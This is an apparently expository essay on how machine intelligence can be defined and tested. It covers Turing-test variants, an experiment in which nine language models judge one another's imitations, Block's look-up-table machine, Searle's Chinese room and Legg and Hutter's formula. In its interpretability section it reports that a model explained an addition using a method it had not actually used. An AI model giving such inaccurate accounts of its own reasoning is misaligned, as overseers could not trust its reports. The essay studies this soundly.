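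These replies save the definition but make it less informative. We already think the tree and the pendulum are unintelligent, so we choose a world in which they do badly, and the score only reflects that judgement. The definition is more useful when somebody has chosen the world for another reason. For example, Frosini suggested that a buyer could compare commercial software agents by how long each survives in a standard simulated market.

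### Why a long life looks like contradiction

Frosini called an entity *contradictory* if the observer sees it twice in the same state and surroundings, and it then acts differently each time. He called an environment *deterministic* if the same pair of reports always leads to the same next report on the surroundings. Both terms are relative to the observer, who may be missing something that explains the difference.

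His theorem concerns an entity with a finite lifetime in a deterministic environment. Let k be the number of items on the entity's list multiplied by the number on the environment's list. If the entity's intelligence is greater than k, it must be contradictory.

Suppose an observer can report that an animal is active, resting or absent, and that its surroundings are light or dark. Then k is 3 × 2, or 6. The animal lives for eight steps, so its intelligence is 7. While it is alive, the observer can give only four different pairs of reports, so one of them must repeat within five steps. Suppose the observer reports "active, light" at step 2 and again at step 5. If the animal and its surroundings always behaved the same way after the same reports, step 6 would look like step 3, step 7 would look like step 4, and the animal would repeat this loop forever. But the animal died, so something broke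 the loop. The surroundings are deterministic and can't have broken it, so the animal must have acted differently in what looked like the same circumstances.

An observer with longer lists has a larger k, and may find nothing contradictory in the same animal. Frosini gives the example of Ludwig Wittgenstein, who came to reject his own early book, the *Tractatus*. A reader who knows his work well may be able to explain the change, while another sees only a contradiction. In 1948, Turing had said much the same about judgements of intelligence.

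Frosini also concluded that any sufficiently intelligent entity is unpredictable. This need not conflict with Dennett's reliance on prediction, because Frosini's observer predicts from the current pair of reports alone and knows nothing about goals. Frosini mentioned a rabbit that escapes a fox by zigzagging unpredictably. An observer who knows what the rabbit wants can't say which way it will jump next, but can predict that it will keep away from the fox.

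The theorem is less about intelligence than the paper's title suggests, because dying can itself be the contradictory act. Suppose an observer watches a real pendulum, which eventually runs down. The observer reports only "left", "right" or "absent", counts a stopped pendulum as absent, and sees no changes in the room, so k is 3. If the pendulum stops after a thousand steps, its intelligence is 999, and it is contradictory because "right" led to "left" hundreds of times and then to "absent". Frosini would again say that this is not a human observer. In that case, the pendulum differs from the person because of his choice of observer, and the theorem applies to both.

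He also ran three simulations, which he took as evidence that the link holds outside the model. In one, a thousand players each met the same twenty people and either cooperated or didn't. About half the players kept to one policy, and the rest switched at random. In all hundred runs the highest scorer was a switcher. But the players who always cooperated all earned the same total as each other, because they met the same people, and the same was true of those who never cooperated. The switchers' behaviour varied, so they had hundreds of chances to hit on a better combination by luck. One would expect a switcher to win whether or not any intelligence was involved.

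### The machine in the judge's chair

Frosini's observer can be a program, such as the referee in a contest between virtual robots. Stuart Watt had already made a machine the judge in Turing's game. His doctoral thesis, *Seeing things as people* (Watt, 1998), is about the human habit of finding minds in things. He argued that the Turing test depends on this habit as much as on the behaviour of the machine being tested, and wondered whether intelligence might be a joint property of a system and its observer.

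Watt therefore proposed an *inverted* Turing test, which examines how the machine judges others. The machine passes if it discriminates about as well as a person does. It should be unable to tell two humans apart, or a human from a machine of its own class, but it should catch any machine that a human judge would catch. A program can fake the inability to tell them apart by guessing, but Watt thought that catching the other machines would take all the background knowledge needed to pass the ordinary test. He conceded that a critical human judge with unlimited time could probably learn the same things by asking questions, but he doubted that people could be so critical in practice.

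Watt noticed that a machine might use private knowledge to recognise a copy of itself, just as a person could pick out an identical twin by asking "What colour are your eyes?" His solution was to forbid such shortcuts.

### Can B tell A from another B?

In the Generalized Turing Test of Mitropolsky and colleagues, the judge's only task is to recognise a copy of itself. They define an agent as any process that alternates between sending and receiving messages and can make random choices. To test A against B, they make one copy of B the judge. The judge talks, with equal probability, either to another copy of B or to A, which is told to imitate B. It must then say which one it talked to. They point out that Turing's test has the same form, since humans are both the judges and the ones being imitated.

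A judge who guesses is right half the time. If B is right with probability p, its *distinguishing advantage* over A is

d(A, B) = p − 1/2

and A passes against B, written A ≥ B, if this is no greater than some small tolerance ε. The definition comes from cryptography. One can also calculate the advantage from two rates:

d(A, B) = (q − f) / 2

where q is how often B accepts a real copy of itself and f is how often it accepts A. If B recognises itself nine times in ten and A fools it four times in ten, the advantage is (0.9 − 0.4) / 2, or 0.25.

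The *Universal Turing Test* has a separate judge, D, who need not resemble either player. D must say whether it is talking to B or to A imitating B. Mitropolsky and colleagues also consider a stricter requirement, that A's replies be statistically close to B's in every possible context, so that no judge could tell them apart. They note that nobody could test this, because there are infinitely many contexts. Naming a judge makes the test practicable, but A may pass for B with one judge and fail with another.

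### Why passing doesn't carry over

Suppose A passes against B, and B passes against C. Then it seems A would also pass against C, because A can do whatever B can, and B can imitate C. If this always held, the relation would be *transitive* and would order agents.

The trouble is that the judge has changed. Suppose B judges by asking only about poetry, and C by asking only about chess. A writes good poetry but can't play chess, and B can do both. B fails to catch A and C fails to catch B, but C would catch A at the first move.

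Mitropolsky and colleagues prove that A does pass against C if B sometimes does C's job. In at least a fraction ζ of the games it judges, B must tell the other player to imitate C, and then question it as though B itself were C. B's questioning must also be statistically close to C's, within γ. A must imitate C at least as well when told to do so directly as when told to imitate B imitating C, except with a probability of at most δ. Finally, B must do no worse than guessing in its remaining games. If α and β are the tolerances at which A passed against B and B against C, then

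d(A, C) ≤ α/ζ + β + γ + δ

If α is 0.01 and the other three terms are 0.02 each, C's advantage over A is at most 0.08 when B takes C's part in half its games. When B does so in one game out of twenty, the limit is 0.26, which allows C to be right about three times in four. In the poetry example ζ is zero, so the theorem gives no limit. Mitropolsky and colleagues don't claim that today's language models meet these conditions.

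A single judge makes the problem easier, because D can ask the same questions throughout. If D does this in a fraction ζ of its games, and some minor conditions hold, its advantage in telling A from C is at most ½(1/ζ − 1) + α/ζ + β. This bound is useful only for a judge who almost always asks the same questions. It is little more than α + β when ζ is 0.99, but when ζ is 0.5 the first term alone is 0.5, which no judge's advantage can exceed anyway.

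An agent can also fail for a reason that has nothing to do with ability. Suppose that every copy of B stores a password and asks the other player for it. B will catch A every time, however capable A is. This is Watt's problem of the twins, but Mitropolsky and colleagues don't forbid the question. They add a version of the test in which A may talk to a specimen of B before the game begins. A asks the specimen for the password, repeats it to the judge and passes perfectly. (A more careful B would not tell strangers its password.)

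### Nine language models judge one another

Mitropolsky and colleagues tried the test on nine language models available in late April 2026. Each model acted as judge opposite all nine, including itself. The researchers ran 40 games for each pairing among Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 25 for each other pairing, for a total of 2,160.

They gave each model a fooling score, for how often the other eight accepted its imitations, and a judging score, for how often it judged correctly. The average of the two is its Turing score. The table compares these scores with two outside rankings. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines several benchmarks, and Arena ranks models by which answers people prefer.

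| Model | Turing score | Fooling | Judging | Artificial Analysis rank | Arena rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.769 | 0.727 | 0.810 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.747 | 0.721 | 0.772 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.729 | 0.907 | 0.550 | 2 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.708 | 0.735 | 0.680 | 4 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.656 | 0.745 | 0.568 | 6 | 6 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.571 | 0.565 | 0.578 | 5 | 3 |
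| Mistral Large | 0.471 | 0.495 | 0.448 | 7 | – |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.454 | 0.395 | 0.513 | 8 | 7 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.445 | 0.380 | 0.510 | 9 | 8 |

The Turing score ranks the models in the same order as Artificial Analysis, except for two swaps between neighbours. That is impressive for a test with no set questions or marking scheme, although the nine models range from very large to quite small, and almost any sensible test would separate the extremes. The agreement with Arena is looser, mainly because of Grok. Agreement is also looser when the two halves of the score are taken separately: DeepSeek fooled judges slightly more often than Gemini or Claude Opus did, and GPT-5.4 came first at fooling but sixth at judging.

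GPT-5.4's record as a judge shows why the two rates have to be considered together. It rejected nearly every player, including real copies of itself. It caught Claude Opus in 39 games out of 40 and Gemini in 36 out of 38, but it recognised a real copy of itself in only 7 out of 39. Its advantage was therefore only about 0.08 over Claude and 0.06 over Gemini. At a tolerance of 0.1, both would pass, even though GPT-5.4 rejected them almost every time. Claude Opus, as a judge, recognised itself in 39 games out of 40 but never caught GPT-5.4's imitation in 40 games.

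At the strictest tolerance, where the judge must have no advantage, the relation was often not transitive. When A passed against B and B passed against C, A also passed against C in just under 60 per cent of cases. This figure rises towards 100 per cent as the tolerance increases, but at a tolerance of one half everyone passes against everyone.

Longer conversations helped the good judges. In a smaller experiment with a fixed number of turns, Claude Opus judged Gemini's imitation correctly 40 per cent of the time after one turn and 90 per cent with three or more. Gemini's accuracy in judging Claude rose from 20 per cent to between 70 and 80. Gemini still fooled Ministral nearly every time, regardless of the number of turns. In the main experiment, where judges could stop at any point, Claude had caught Gemini in only 22 of 40 games. Claude may have decided too early, though chance could account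 for part of the difference.

Meeting a specimen first had mixed effects. Gemini's imitation of Claude Opus became practically indistinguishable from the original, but its imitation of Mistral Large got worse. Mitropolsky and colleagues read ten transcripts from pairings where the specimen had made the imitation worse, and found that the imitator sometimes reduced what it had seen to a checklist or a caricature.

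### Judges who can rank and judges who can't

For the Universal Turing Test, Mitropolsky and colleagues used four models as fixed judges. These four and GPT-5.4 took turns imitating one another, and each judge saw each pair of imitator and target ten times. The paper gives a total of 80 tests, which matches the number of combinations of judge, imitator and target, so there seem to have been about 800 games with an imitator. Ten games per combination is very few, because a judge who tossed a coin would get seven or more of the ten right about one time in six.

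Each score below is the average of how often the judge accepted a model's imitations and how often it rejected other models' imitations of that model. The scores exclude games in which the judge's own model was a player.

| Judge | Share of imitations accepted | Scores of the other four models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 0.29 to 0.77 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1% | 0.48 to 0.52 |
| Qwen3 32B | 77% | 0.43 to 0.57 |
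| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 90% | 0.45 to 0.57 |

As judge, Claude ranked GPT-5.4 highest and Qwen lowest among the other models, and still separated some of them at a tolerance of 0.3. Its ranking agreed with the main experiment's. DeepSeek and Qwen accepted most imitations and could not rank the models at any tolerance above zero.

Mitropolsky and colleagues say that Gemini also ranked the models clearly. Its order is harder to accept as a ranking of imitators, because Gemini accepted only one of 120 imitations. If it rejects everyone's imitations, its advantage depends almost entirely on how often it recognises the real thing, and its order would show which models it recognises most often. Mitropolsky and colleagues acknowledge the general problem in a footnote, saying that a judge who can tell every model from every other produces no order.

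A judge has to be good enough to detect the differences in question, but not so good that everyone fails. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (Ng, 2025) gives a rule for the first requirement. Ng calls a system intelligent with respect to a concept if, given examples of it, the system can produce new ones that a chosen set of judges can't tell from the originals. Each judge has a margin of error and cannot verify a performance that is closer to the originals than that margin. By this rule, DeepSeek's verdicts provide little evidence about whether Gemini or GPT-5.4 is the better imitator.

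### Does it take intelligence to imitate?

Mitropolsky and colleagues describe their relation as a way to define relative intelligence, so that A ≥ B would mean something like "A is at least as intelligent as B". The password example counts against this. A program that only asked for a password and supplied it when asked would be a perfect judge of its own kind, with a judging score of 1. Even if it never fooled anybody, its Turing score would be 0.5, higher than the scores of three of the nine language models.

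In *Turing Tests with Turing Machines*, Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues had considered replacing the human judge and the human player with programs. They argued that, in general, how hard a thing is to imitate isn't proportional to how intelligent it is. The difficulty seems to depend on how long a description the thing needs. A program that reads out a long table of random digits is very hard to copy without the table, but nobody would call it intelligent.

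A machine can also pass while ignoring the questions. Chutchev (2010), in *A Formalization of the Turing Test*, proved that some machine will do this if the judge and the other player both follow fixed programs. Everything the judge will ask is settled in advance, so the machine needs only the right answers in the right order. Chutchev also proved that no general procedure can construct such a machine from a description of the judge and the other player. The language models make random choices and start each game afresh, so a single list of answers wouldn't be enough to fool them. But the proof shows that a machine may pass against one known judge without understanding anything.

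The transcripts give some idea of what the language models were judging. Of the games with any conversation, 88.5 per cent included a question about style, identity or similar topics, and 62.6 per cent included one about mathematics, science, coding or facts. Only 7.2 per cent had questions of the second kind but none of the first. Human judges in recent Turing tests have asked about logic or mathematics far less often, in about 3 per cent of conversations.

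Mitropolsky and colleagues then repeated some games with new instructions. The judge could not ask about identity or rely on mannerisms, and had to ask at least one question that tested ability. As judge, Claude Opus had caught Qwen in 24 games out of 25, and now caught it in 7. It had caught Gemini in 22 games out of 40, and now caught it in 1 out of 25. When the instructions also told Claude to ask the hardest questions whose answers it could check, it caught Qwen 15 times and Gemini 5 times. It caught the much smaller Ministral in 24 games out of 25 under both sets of instructions. Ability evidently made some difference, but Claude had relied largely on mannerisms to catch Qwen.

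A model may also lose for reasons unrelated to ability. In one game, Claude was supposed to imitate Gemini but admitted the pretence under questioning. The judge asked for a haiku about its true identity, and Claude wrote one that ended with its own name "beneath the veil".

In the paper's appendix, Mitropolsky and colleagues write that the agreement with outside rankings is evidence that the test picks up some meaningful structure among these nine models, but doesn't by itself establish that the test measures a single underlying quantity such as general intelligence. They leave open which abilities make a model good at imitating others or at catching them.

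## The view that intelligence lies in the inner process

Chutchev's machine can pass against one known judge with a single list of answers. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), imagined a machine with enough lists to pass against every judge. He wanted to show that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the information processing that produces it, a view he called *psychologism*. If he is right, a thinking system and a thoughtless one could reply in the same words. A judge who saw only the words would have to give both the same verdict and would be wrong about one of them, however many other judges agreed.

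### A machine with every answer

Block began by removing the judge from the definition. He wrote that human judges may reject an intelligent machine because its style seems mechanical, and may accept a mindless one. His example was ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words such as "father" and answering with stock questions. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Block thought it silly to make the nature of thought depend on how gullible people are.

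He therefore considered a definition that doesn't depend on a judge, in which intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He doubted that anyone could define "sensible" without assuming what was in question, but he accepted the word for the sake of argument. He then described a machine that meets the definition.

A large team of programmers lists every conversation that two people could type in an hour, and keeps those in which the second speaker's replies are sensible. To keep that speaker consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. When the judge answers, the machine finds a conversation that begins with those three lines and types the fourth, and so on until the hour is up.

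The machine always replies sensibly, yet Block concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. But he thought a machine might be intelligent if its programmers gave it general methods of learning and solving problems. Its intelligence would then be its own, just as a child's is its own although its parents produced it. Block's psychologism rules out only some ways of producing the right behaviour, and doesn't require a machine to work as we do. If we met Martians who talked and behaved like us but whose minds used quite different methods, he thought it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent.

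Block supported this with a story about a man called Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves onto the other's board. The philosopher Georges Rey told Block that this had really happened. Most people would say that Jones had fooled his audience, but someone who thinks an observer's verdict makes an action intelligent could say that his moves were intelligent until the audience found out about the copying.

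In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013), the Yale computer scientist Drew McDermott denies that the machine is obviously stupid. He asks us to suppose that cognitive scientists have written a program that works as a human mind does. Programmers often make software faster by storing results in advance. An automatic tool that did this thoroughly enough would turn the whole program into a table, without anyone having to think up the replies. If the original program was intelligent, McDermott argues, we can't assume that the faster version isn't.

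This is a good reply to the remark about the programmers, but Block had said in a footnote that the machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it, because its processing is so elementary. McDermott thinks Block considers only the program that searches the table and ignores the table itself. But if somebody fills in the table by running the intelligent program on every possible conversation, the thinking is finished before the judge arrives, and looking up the result seems more like playing a recording of a pianist than playing the piano.

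*Behaviorism and psychologism* offers another reply, that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. The machine's conversation does have limits. For example, a table recorded last year contains nothing about this year's news, though Block answered that an intelligent Robinson Crusoe wouldn't know the news either.

### How big the table would be

Block took an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words. He supposed, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains a hundred such sentences, the number of possible conversations is

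(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Even if one atom could store a whole conversation, the machine would need the atoms of 10¹⁴²⁰ such universes.

Block pointed out that the programmers can save space by storing a tree, in which conversations that begin alike share their opening lines. They then need only one reply to each thing the judge might say at each point. If the judge types every other sentence, the table grows like this:

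| Sentences the judge has typed | Replies needed at that point | Compared with the number of atoms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10¹⁵ | one reply for every 10⁶⁵ atoms |
| 5 | 10⁷⁵ | one reply for every 100,000 atoms |
| 6 | 10⁹⁰ | 10 billion replies for every atom |
| 50 | 10⁷⁵⁰ | 10⁶⁷⁰ replies for every atom |

The tree is a vast improvement on the list, but the machine still runs out of atoms at the judge's sixth sentence.

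Block replied that his machine only has to be logically possible. Anyone who says that intelligence *is* the capacity to reply sensibly is making a claim about a concept, and one conceivable exception refutes it. He added that matter might be infinitely divisible somewhere, so that a tape the size of a human head could hold the whole table. He also suggested that a more practical machine, one that did no better than most people, might manage with a fairly small table and some tricks like ELIZA's, since people misread questions, get bored and ramble.

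### Shieber's calculation

Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, agrees with Block that the machine is conceivable and that passing the test therefore doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) asks how strongly passing the test supports a claim of intelligence in the universe we live in. He compares the test to an *interactive proof*, a method from theoretical computer science in which one party convinces another of a claim by answering unpredictable questions.

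Suppose Peter says two large networks of dots and lines are different, meaning that neither is the other redrawn. Victoria can't check this herself. She secretly picks one network, redraws it with the dots shuffled and asks Peter which one she started from. If the networks differ, Peter can work it out with enough computing power. If they are the same, the drawing could have come from either, so he has to guess. His chance of guessing correctly k times in a row is 1 in 2ᵏ, which is about one in a million for twenty rounds. Victoria never sees a proof in the ordinary sense, but she can make the chance of error as small as she likes by adding rounds.

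In the Turing test, the judge is in Victoria's position and the machine is in Peter's. Shieber uses the comparison to argue that a machine's performance in a few conversations can show how it would perform in conversations that never took place. Suppose we say that a machine has a general capacity for conversation if it would reply sensibly in more than half of all possible conversations. A judge tries k conversations at random, and the machine does well in more than three quarters of them. The probability that a machine without the capacity would do this is less than

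e^(−k/16)

The probability is about 1 in 500 for a hundred conversations and 1 in 10²⁷ for a thousand. It deals with the possibility that a monkey at a typewriter passed by luck, but not with Block's machine, which has the capacity to pass.

To exclude that machine, Shieber compares the length of the conversation with the size of the table. Every extra bit in the judge's remarks doubles the number of conversations the table has to cover, so a store of S bits can last for only about log₂ S bits of conversation. Shieber assumes that the smallest region able to hold one bit is about 10⁻³⁵ metres across, which means the universe could store at most 10¹⁸⁴ bits. He rounds this up to 10²⁰⁰, enough for about 670 bits of conversation. Written English carries roughly one bit per letter, so the table would run out after about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. If the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰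 bits, the table would last for about 800 words, still under five minutes.

Work on quantum gravity suggests that the information a region can hold depends on its surface area, which lowers the estimated limit for the universe to about 10¹²⁰ bits. Shieber says this limit applies even if matter is infinitely divisible, so Block's head-sized tape is impossible too.

Shieber's later paper, *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), took account of the time needed to fetch an answer. No signal travels faster than light, so a machine can't use any part of its table that is too far away to affect the reply in time. This reduces the limit to about 27 seconds, however old or large the universe is. A machine a mile in radius that stored a trillion bits in every cubic centimetre would last less than six seconds.

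The formula in this argument assumes that the conversations are a random sample, but people tend to ask about familiar things. A machine with a stock of answers to common questions could do well if nobody asked it anything unusual. Shieber replies that a good judge should do better than random sampling, because he can follow up a suspicious answer. But a judge who keeps to subjects that the machine's programmers have prepared for learns almost nothing. Someone who reads the transcript afterwards can't tell whether this happened, so Shieber holds that the test convinces only the judge who took part.

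Running two tests at once can also make the evidence unreliable. Shieber wrote a six-line program that passes each judge's messages to the other judge, as Jones did with the chess moves. Each judge has a sensible conversation, although the program writes none of the replies.

### Good evidence and a bad definition

Block and Shieber can both be right, because a definition has to meet a higher standard than evidence does. Two people could conceivably have the same fingerprints, so being a certain person isn't simply a matter of having certain fingerprints, but that possibility gives the police no reason to stop using them. Block's machine likewise shows that being intelligent isn't the same as being able to pass the test, while Shieber's calculation shows that nobody who runs a test of several minutes needs to worry about meeting that machine.

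Shieber's argument does not support Proudfoot's claim that the average judge's response is part of what makes a machine intelligent. He uses the judge to rule out one kind of inner process, storing every answer in advance, so he treats the verdict as evidence.

Shieber's calculation applies only to a machine that relies entirely on memory, not to Block's combination of a modest table and some tricks. A human judge would have to detect that combination by asking good questions. Shieber says that he has answered only Block's argument, and that another argument against the test might succeed.

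Block himself described a computer that could imitate you by calculating the path of every particle in your body. It wouldn't need a table that grew with the conversation, since it would solve the same equations repeatedly. Block thought such a machine would be calculating paths and not thinking, but Shieber reports that he later said this went too far. This example is certainly less convincing than the table, because whatever your brain does to work out an answer has a counterpart somewhere in the calculation.

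### The Chinese room

The American philosopher John Searle made a broader attack that applies to every computer program, not just to a table. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a book of English rules for choosing which Chinese symbols to hand out in response to those handed in. The people outside are asking him questions about a story, and the rules are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's. He answers questions in English equally well. He understands the English but none of the Chinese, so a judge who compared the answers would miss the difference. Searle concluded that following a program is never enough for understanding.

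Some critics replied that Searle is only one part of a system and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, but he still wouldn't know that one of the symbols meant "hamburger". His critics can say that he would contain a second system which does know this. Searle found that incredible. He thought the only reason to believe it was that the answers were good, and he disputed that good answers show understanding.

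Gershenson replied to Searle in his thesis that even an unconscious machine could give an intelligent answer. He added that people aren't fully conscious of what they do either, since we drive cars without knowing how the engine works and think without knowing how our minds work. He concluded that people and machines both have degrees of consciousness, though people so far have more.

His first point follows directly from his definition. The second doesn't address Searle's complaint, which is that he doesn't know what the symbols mean. Searle already knows how the room works, because he knows the rules perfectly well. By contrast, an English speaker who knows nothing about brains still knows what a hamburger is.

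### What each side means by "intelligent"

Part of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "intelligence". Block used it to mean having any thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else. Shieber (2004) uses it in the same sense in his introduction to an anthology on the Turing test, but remarks that when he calls his son intelligent he usually means more than that the boy can think. Searle wrote about understanding, which for him includes knowing what one's words refer to. All three apply their terms to the thing that acts, whereas Gershenson applies "intelligent" to the action.

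Gershenson could therefore call the machine's pun intelligent and still agree with Block that the machine isn't, just as we can praise a move in a chess book without thinking that the book plays chess. But Block's claim was also about behaviour, and he would credit the pun's cleverness to the person who thought of it, not to the machine that typed it. They disagree here because, for Block, the way behaviour was produced can overturn a judgement that Gershenson based on what the machine did.

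Shieber explains the disagreement with two comparisons. For people who reject the Turing test, he says, intelligence is like a cold. A boy can cough and stay in bed without having a cold, because a cold requires a germ. People who accept the test see intelligence as more like fluency in Italian. If Pietro has talked to you in perfect Italian for an hour, it makes no sense to say he was only pretending to be fluent. But Block could ask whether a man who had memorised an hour of Italian replies without understanding them was fluent. Many people would say no, which suggests that fluency also depends on more than performance.

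Lagunez's definition doesn't settle whether intelligence lies in the inner process, because an observer may insist on examining that process before judging. The observer could then call Jones's moves unintelligent for Block's reason. That verdict would depend on the process, and it would be wrong if the observer had misunderstood how Jones produced the moves.

### From the answers to what produced them

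Block's machine is less of a problem for James Moor's 1976 proposal that the imitation game provides inductive evidence that a machine thinks, because Moor didn't need the evidence to be conclusive. On this reading, a judge infers from a machine's answers what goes on inside it.

Shieber describes this as an inference to the best explanation. The philosopher Douglas Stalker objected in 1978 that a better explanation of the machine's success is that it is following a computational procedure. Moor replied that intelligence explains the success at least as well. The two explanations needn't compete. A chess computer follows a procedure, and that procedure may also work by looking for good moves. Stalker's explanation excludes intelligence only if we assume, with Searle, that no procedure could amount to thinking.

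Shieber doubted that Moor's approach would satisfy Block, because it is hard to say whether "the machine is intelligent" explains the answers better than "the machine is looking them up" without assuming the conclusion. But if, as Shieber himself calculated, no look-up table could sustain a conversation for a minute, Moor can rule out pure look-up as the explanation for a good hour-long conversation. Many other explanations remain, including mixtures of memory, tricks and real problem-solving, and a judge who sees only the answers may not be able to tell them apart.

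### Looking inside a language model

Researchers can now sometimes see which of these explanations is correct. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku produced particular answers. They trained a second network to reproduce the output of parts of the model using "features", many of which respond to something recognisable, such as references to Texas. For each question, they drew a graph of how the features influenced one another and the next word. They tested the graph by suppressing or replacing features in the original model.

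In one experiment, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. It could have learned to follow "Dallas" and "capital" with "Austin", without using the fact that Dallas is in Texas. The researchers found some direct influence of this kind, but also a two-step route from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". A judge who read only the word "Austin" couldn't have known that the model had used the step through Texas.

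To add 36 and 59, the model used two routes. One estimated the rough size of the answer, and the other worked like a small look-up table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they produced 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the 1. Turing's oral examiner, who asks a candidate to explain an answer, would have formed the wrong idea of how the model got it.

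These results favour Block's side on the main point. The model reached each answer in a particular way, which neither the answer nor the model's own explanation revealed and no judge's opinion could have changed. The Dallas experiment also supports Moor, since someone who inferred from the correct answer that the model had reasoned in two steps would have been largely right. The sum is harder to classify because Block contrasted looking up an answer with working it out, and the model did some of each. Somebody still has to decide how much looking up is compatible with intelligence. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

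## The view that measured performance should replace the judge

Someone who just needs a working machine may not care how much of an answer it looked up. In *Universal Intelligence*, the AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007) wrote of Block's machine, which has every reply stored in advance, that they "simply do not care" whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic table, provided that it can solve a huge range of problems. They proposed to measure intelligence by adding up results, without asking for anybody's opinion.

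### Work that people can't mark

Hernández-Orallo (2020), in *Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test*, argues for removing people from the test, both as judges and as the standard a machine has to match.

A human standard limits what a test can show. In CIFAR-10, a well-known image-recognition test, people supply the correct labels, so a program with "superhuman" accuracy has only agreed with those people more often than other people do. In the video game Pac-Man, a program reached the maximum of 999,990 points, nearly four times the best human score of 266,330. But the points are arbitrary, so nobody can say what it means to be four times as good at the game. Hernández-Orallo contrasts these cases with the diagnosis of brain cancer. Whether a patient develops cancer within five years doesn't depend on what any doctor predicted, so the records would show if a program's predictions were better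 than every doctor's.

CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a notice from a research centre at Cambridge, describes an article in *Science*. The article argues that the Turing test's focus on human-like intelligence still shapes discussion of artificial general intelligence, long after researchers stopped using the test as a benchmark.

Hernández-Orallo objects to human judges because marking an answer can take as much thought as producing it. Judging a translation of a poem well, for example, takes much of the skill needed to write it. Other work is easier to mark. Checking a proof is usually easier than finding one, and anyone can see whether a robot has got out of a maze, even if the maze was hard to design. But when people mark work like the translation, he argues, their verdicts tend to be subjective and unreliable, and the problem gets worse as the machines improve. By 2020, people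 trying to tell news articles by the language model GPT-3 from articles by human writers were right only 52 per cent of the time.

Hernández-Orallo would replace the human judge with a machine. It would use the previous answers to choose questions that the system has about an even chance of getting right, since very easy and very hard ones reveal little. The machine judge might not need to be as capable as the system it examines, just as a listener can recognise a good pianist without being able to play. But somebody still has to decide which abilities to measure. For self-driving cars, he would drop the comparison with an average driver and look at accident rates, efficiency and pollution. Instruments can measure all of these, but people would still have to judge how much extra pollution to accept in return for fewer accidents.

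### One score for every agent

Legg and Hutter wanted a single score for any agent. They defined intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In their model, the agent and its environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment sends back an observation and a numerical reward. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins a dollar if it is right. If the coins are fair, the agent should always guess one, but a clever agent would change its guess if they turned out to be biased.

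The score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses each action from everything that has happened so far, and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the policy's expected total reward in that environment, which Legg and Hutter limit to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment on some chosen computer, the *reference machine*. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count for more. Σ adds up the results for every environment that a computer could simulate and that keeps total reward within the limit.

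The sum covers many environments because a single success may be luck. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or no?" about each. In the first twelve rounds, anyone who says yes gets the note. In the thirteenth, he will shoot anyone who says yes, but the player doesn't know this. A dim player who never noticed the pattern may say no and survive, but yes was still the more intelligent answer given the earlier rounds.

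Legg and Hutter had to weight the environments because there are infinitely many, and they gave simpler ones more weight. They justified this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next, but an intelligence test would mark that answer wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to Occam's razor as a basis for the definition. One can prefer simple explanations without thinking that success in simple environments should count for more.

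No program can compute K for every environment, so Legg and Hutter offered a definition of intelligence and left practical tests for later. They said the definition doesn't depend on any subjective criteria, whereas the result of a Turing test depends on who the judges are.

### Two environments and two policies

An invented example illustrates the formula. An agent has two buttons, up and down. An environment called Steady rewards every press of up. Another, called Switch, rewards every press that differs from the one before, starting with the second press. In both, the first possible reward is 1/2, the next 1/4, then 1/8 and so on, so no agent can earn more than 1 in total.

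One policy always presses up. It earns 1 in Steady and nothing in Switch. The other alternates, starting with up. It earns 1 in Switch and 2/3 in Steady, where it gets every other reward (1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 and so on).

Suppose that these are the only environments, and that the shortest programs for Steady and Switch are 2 and 4 bits long. (Real programs would be longer.) Steady then has a weight of 1/4 and Switch has a weight of 1/16. The lengths might be reversed on a different reference machine that has a very short command for comparing a press with the previous one.

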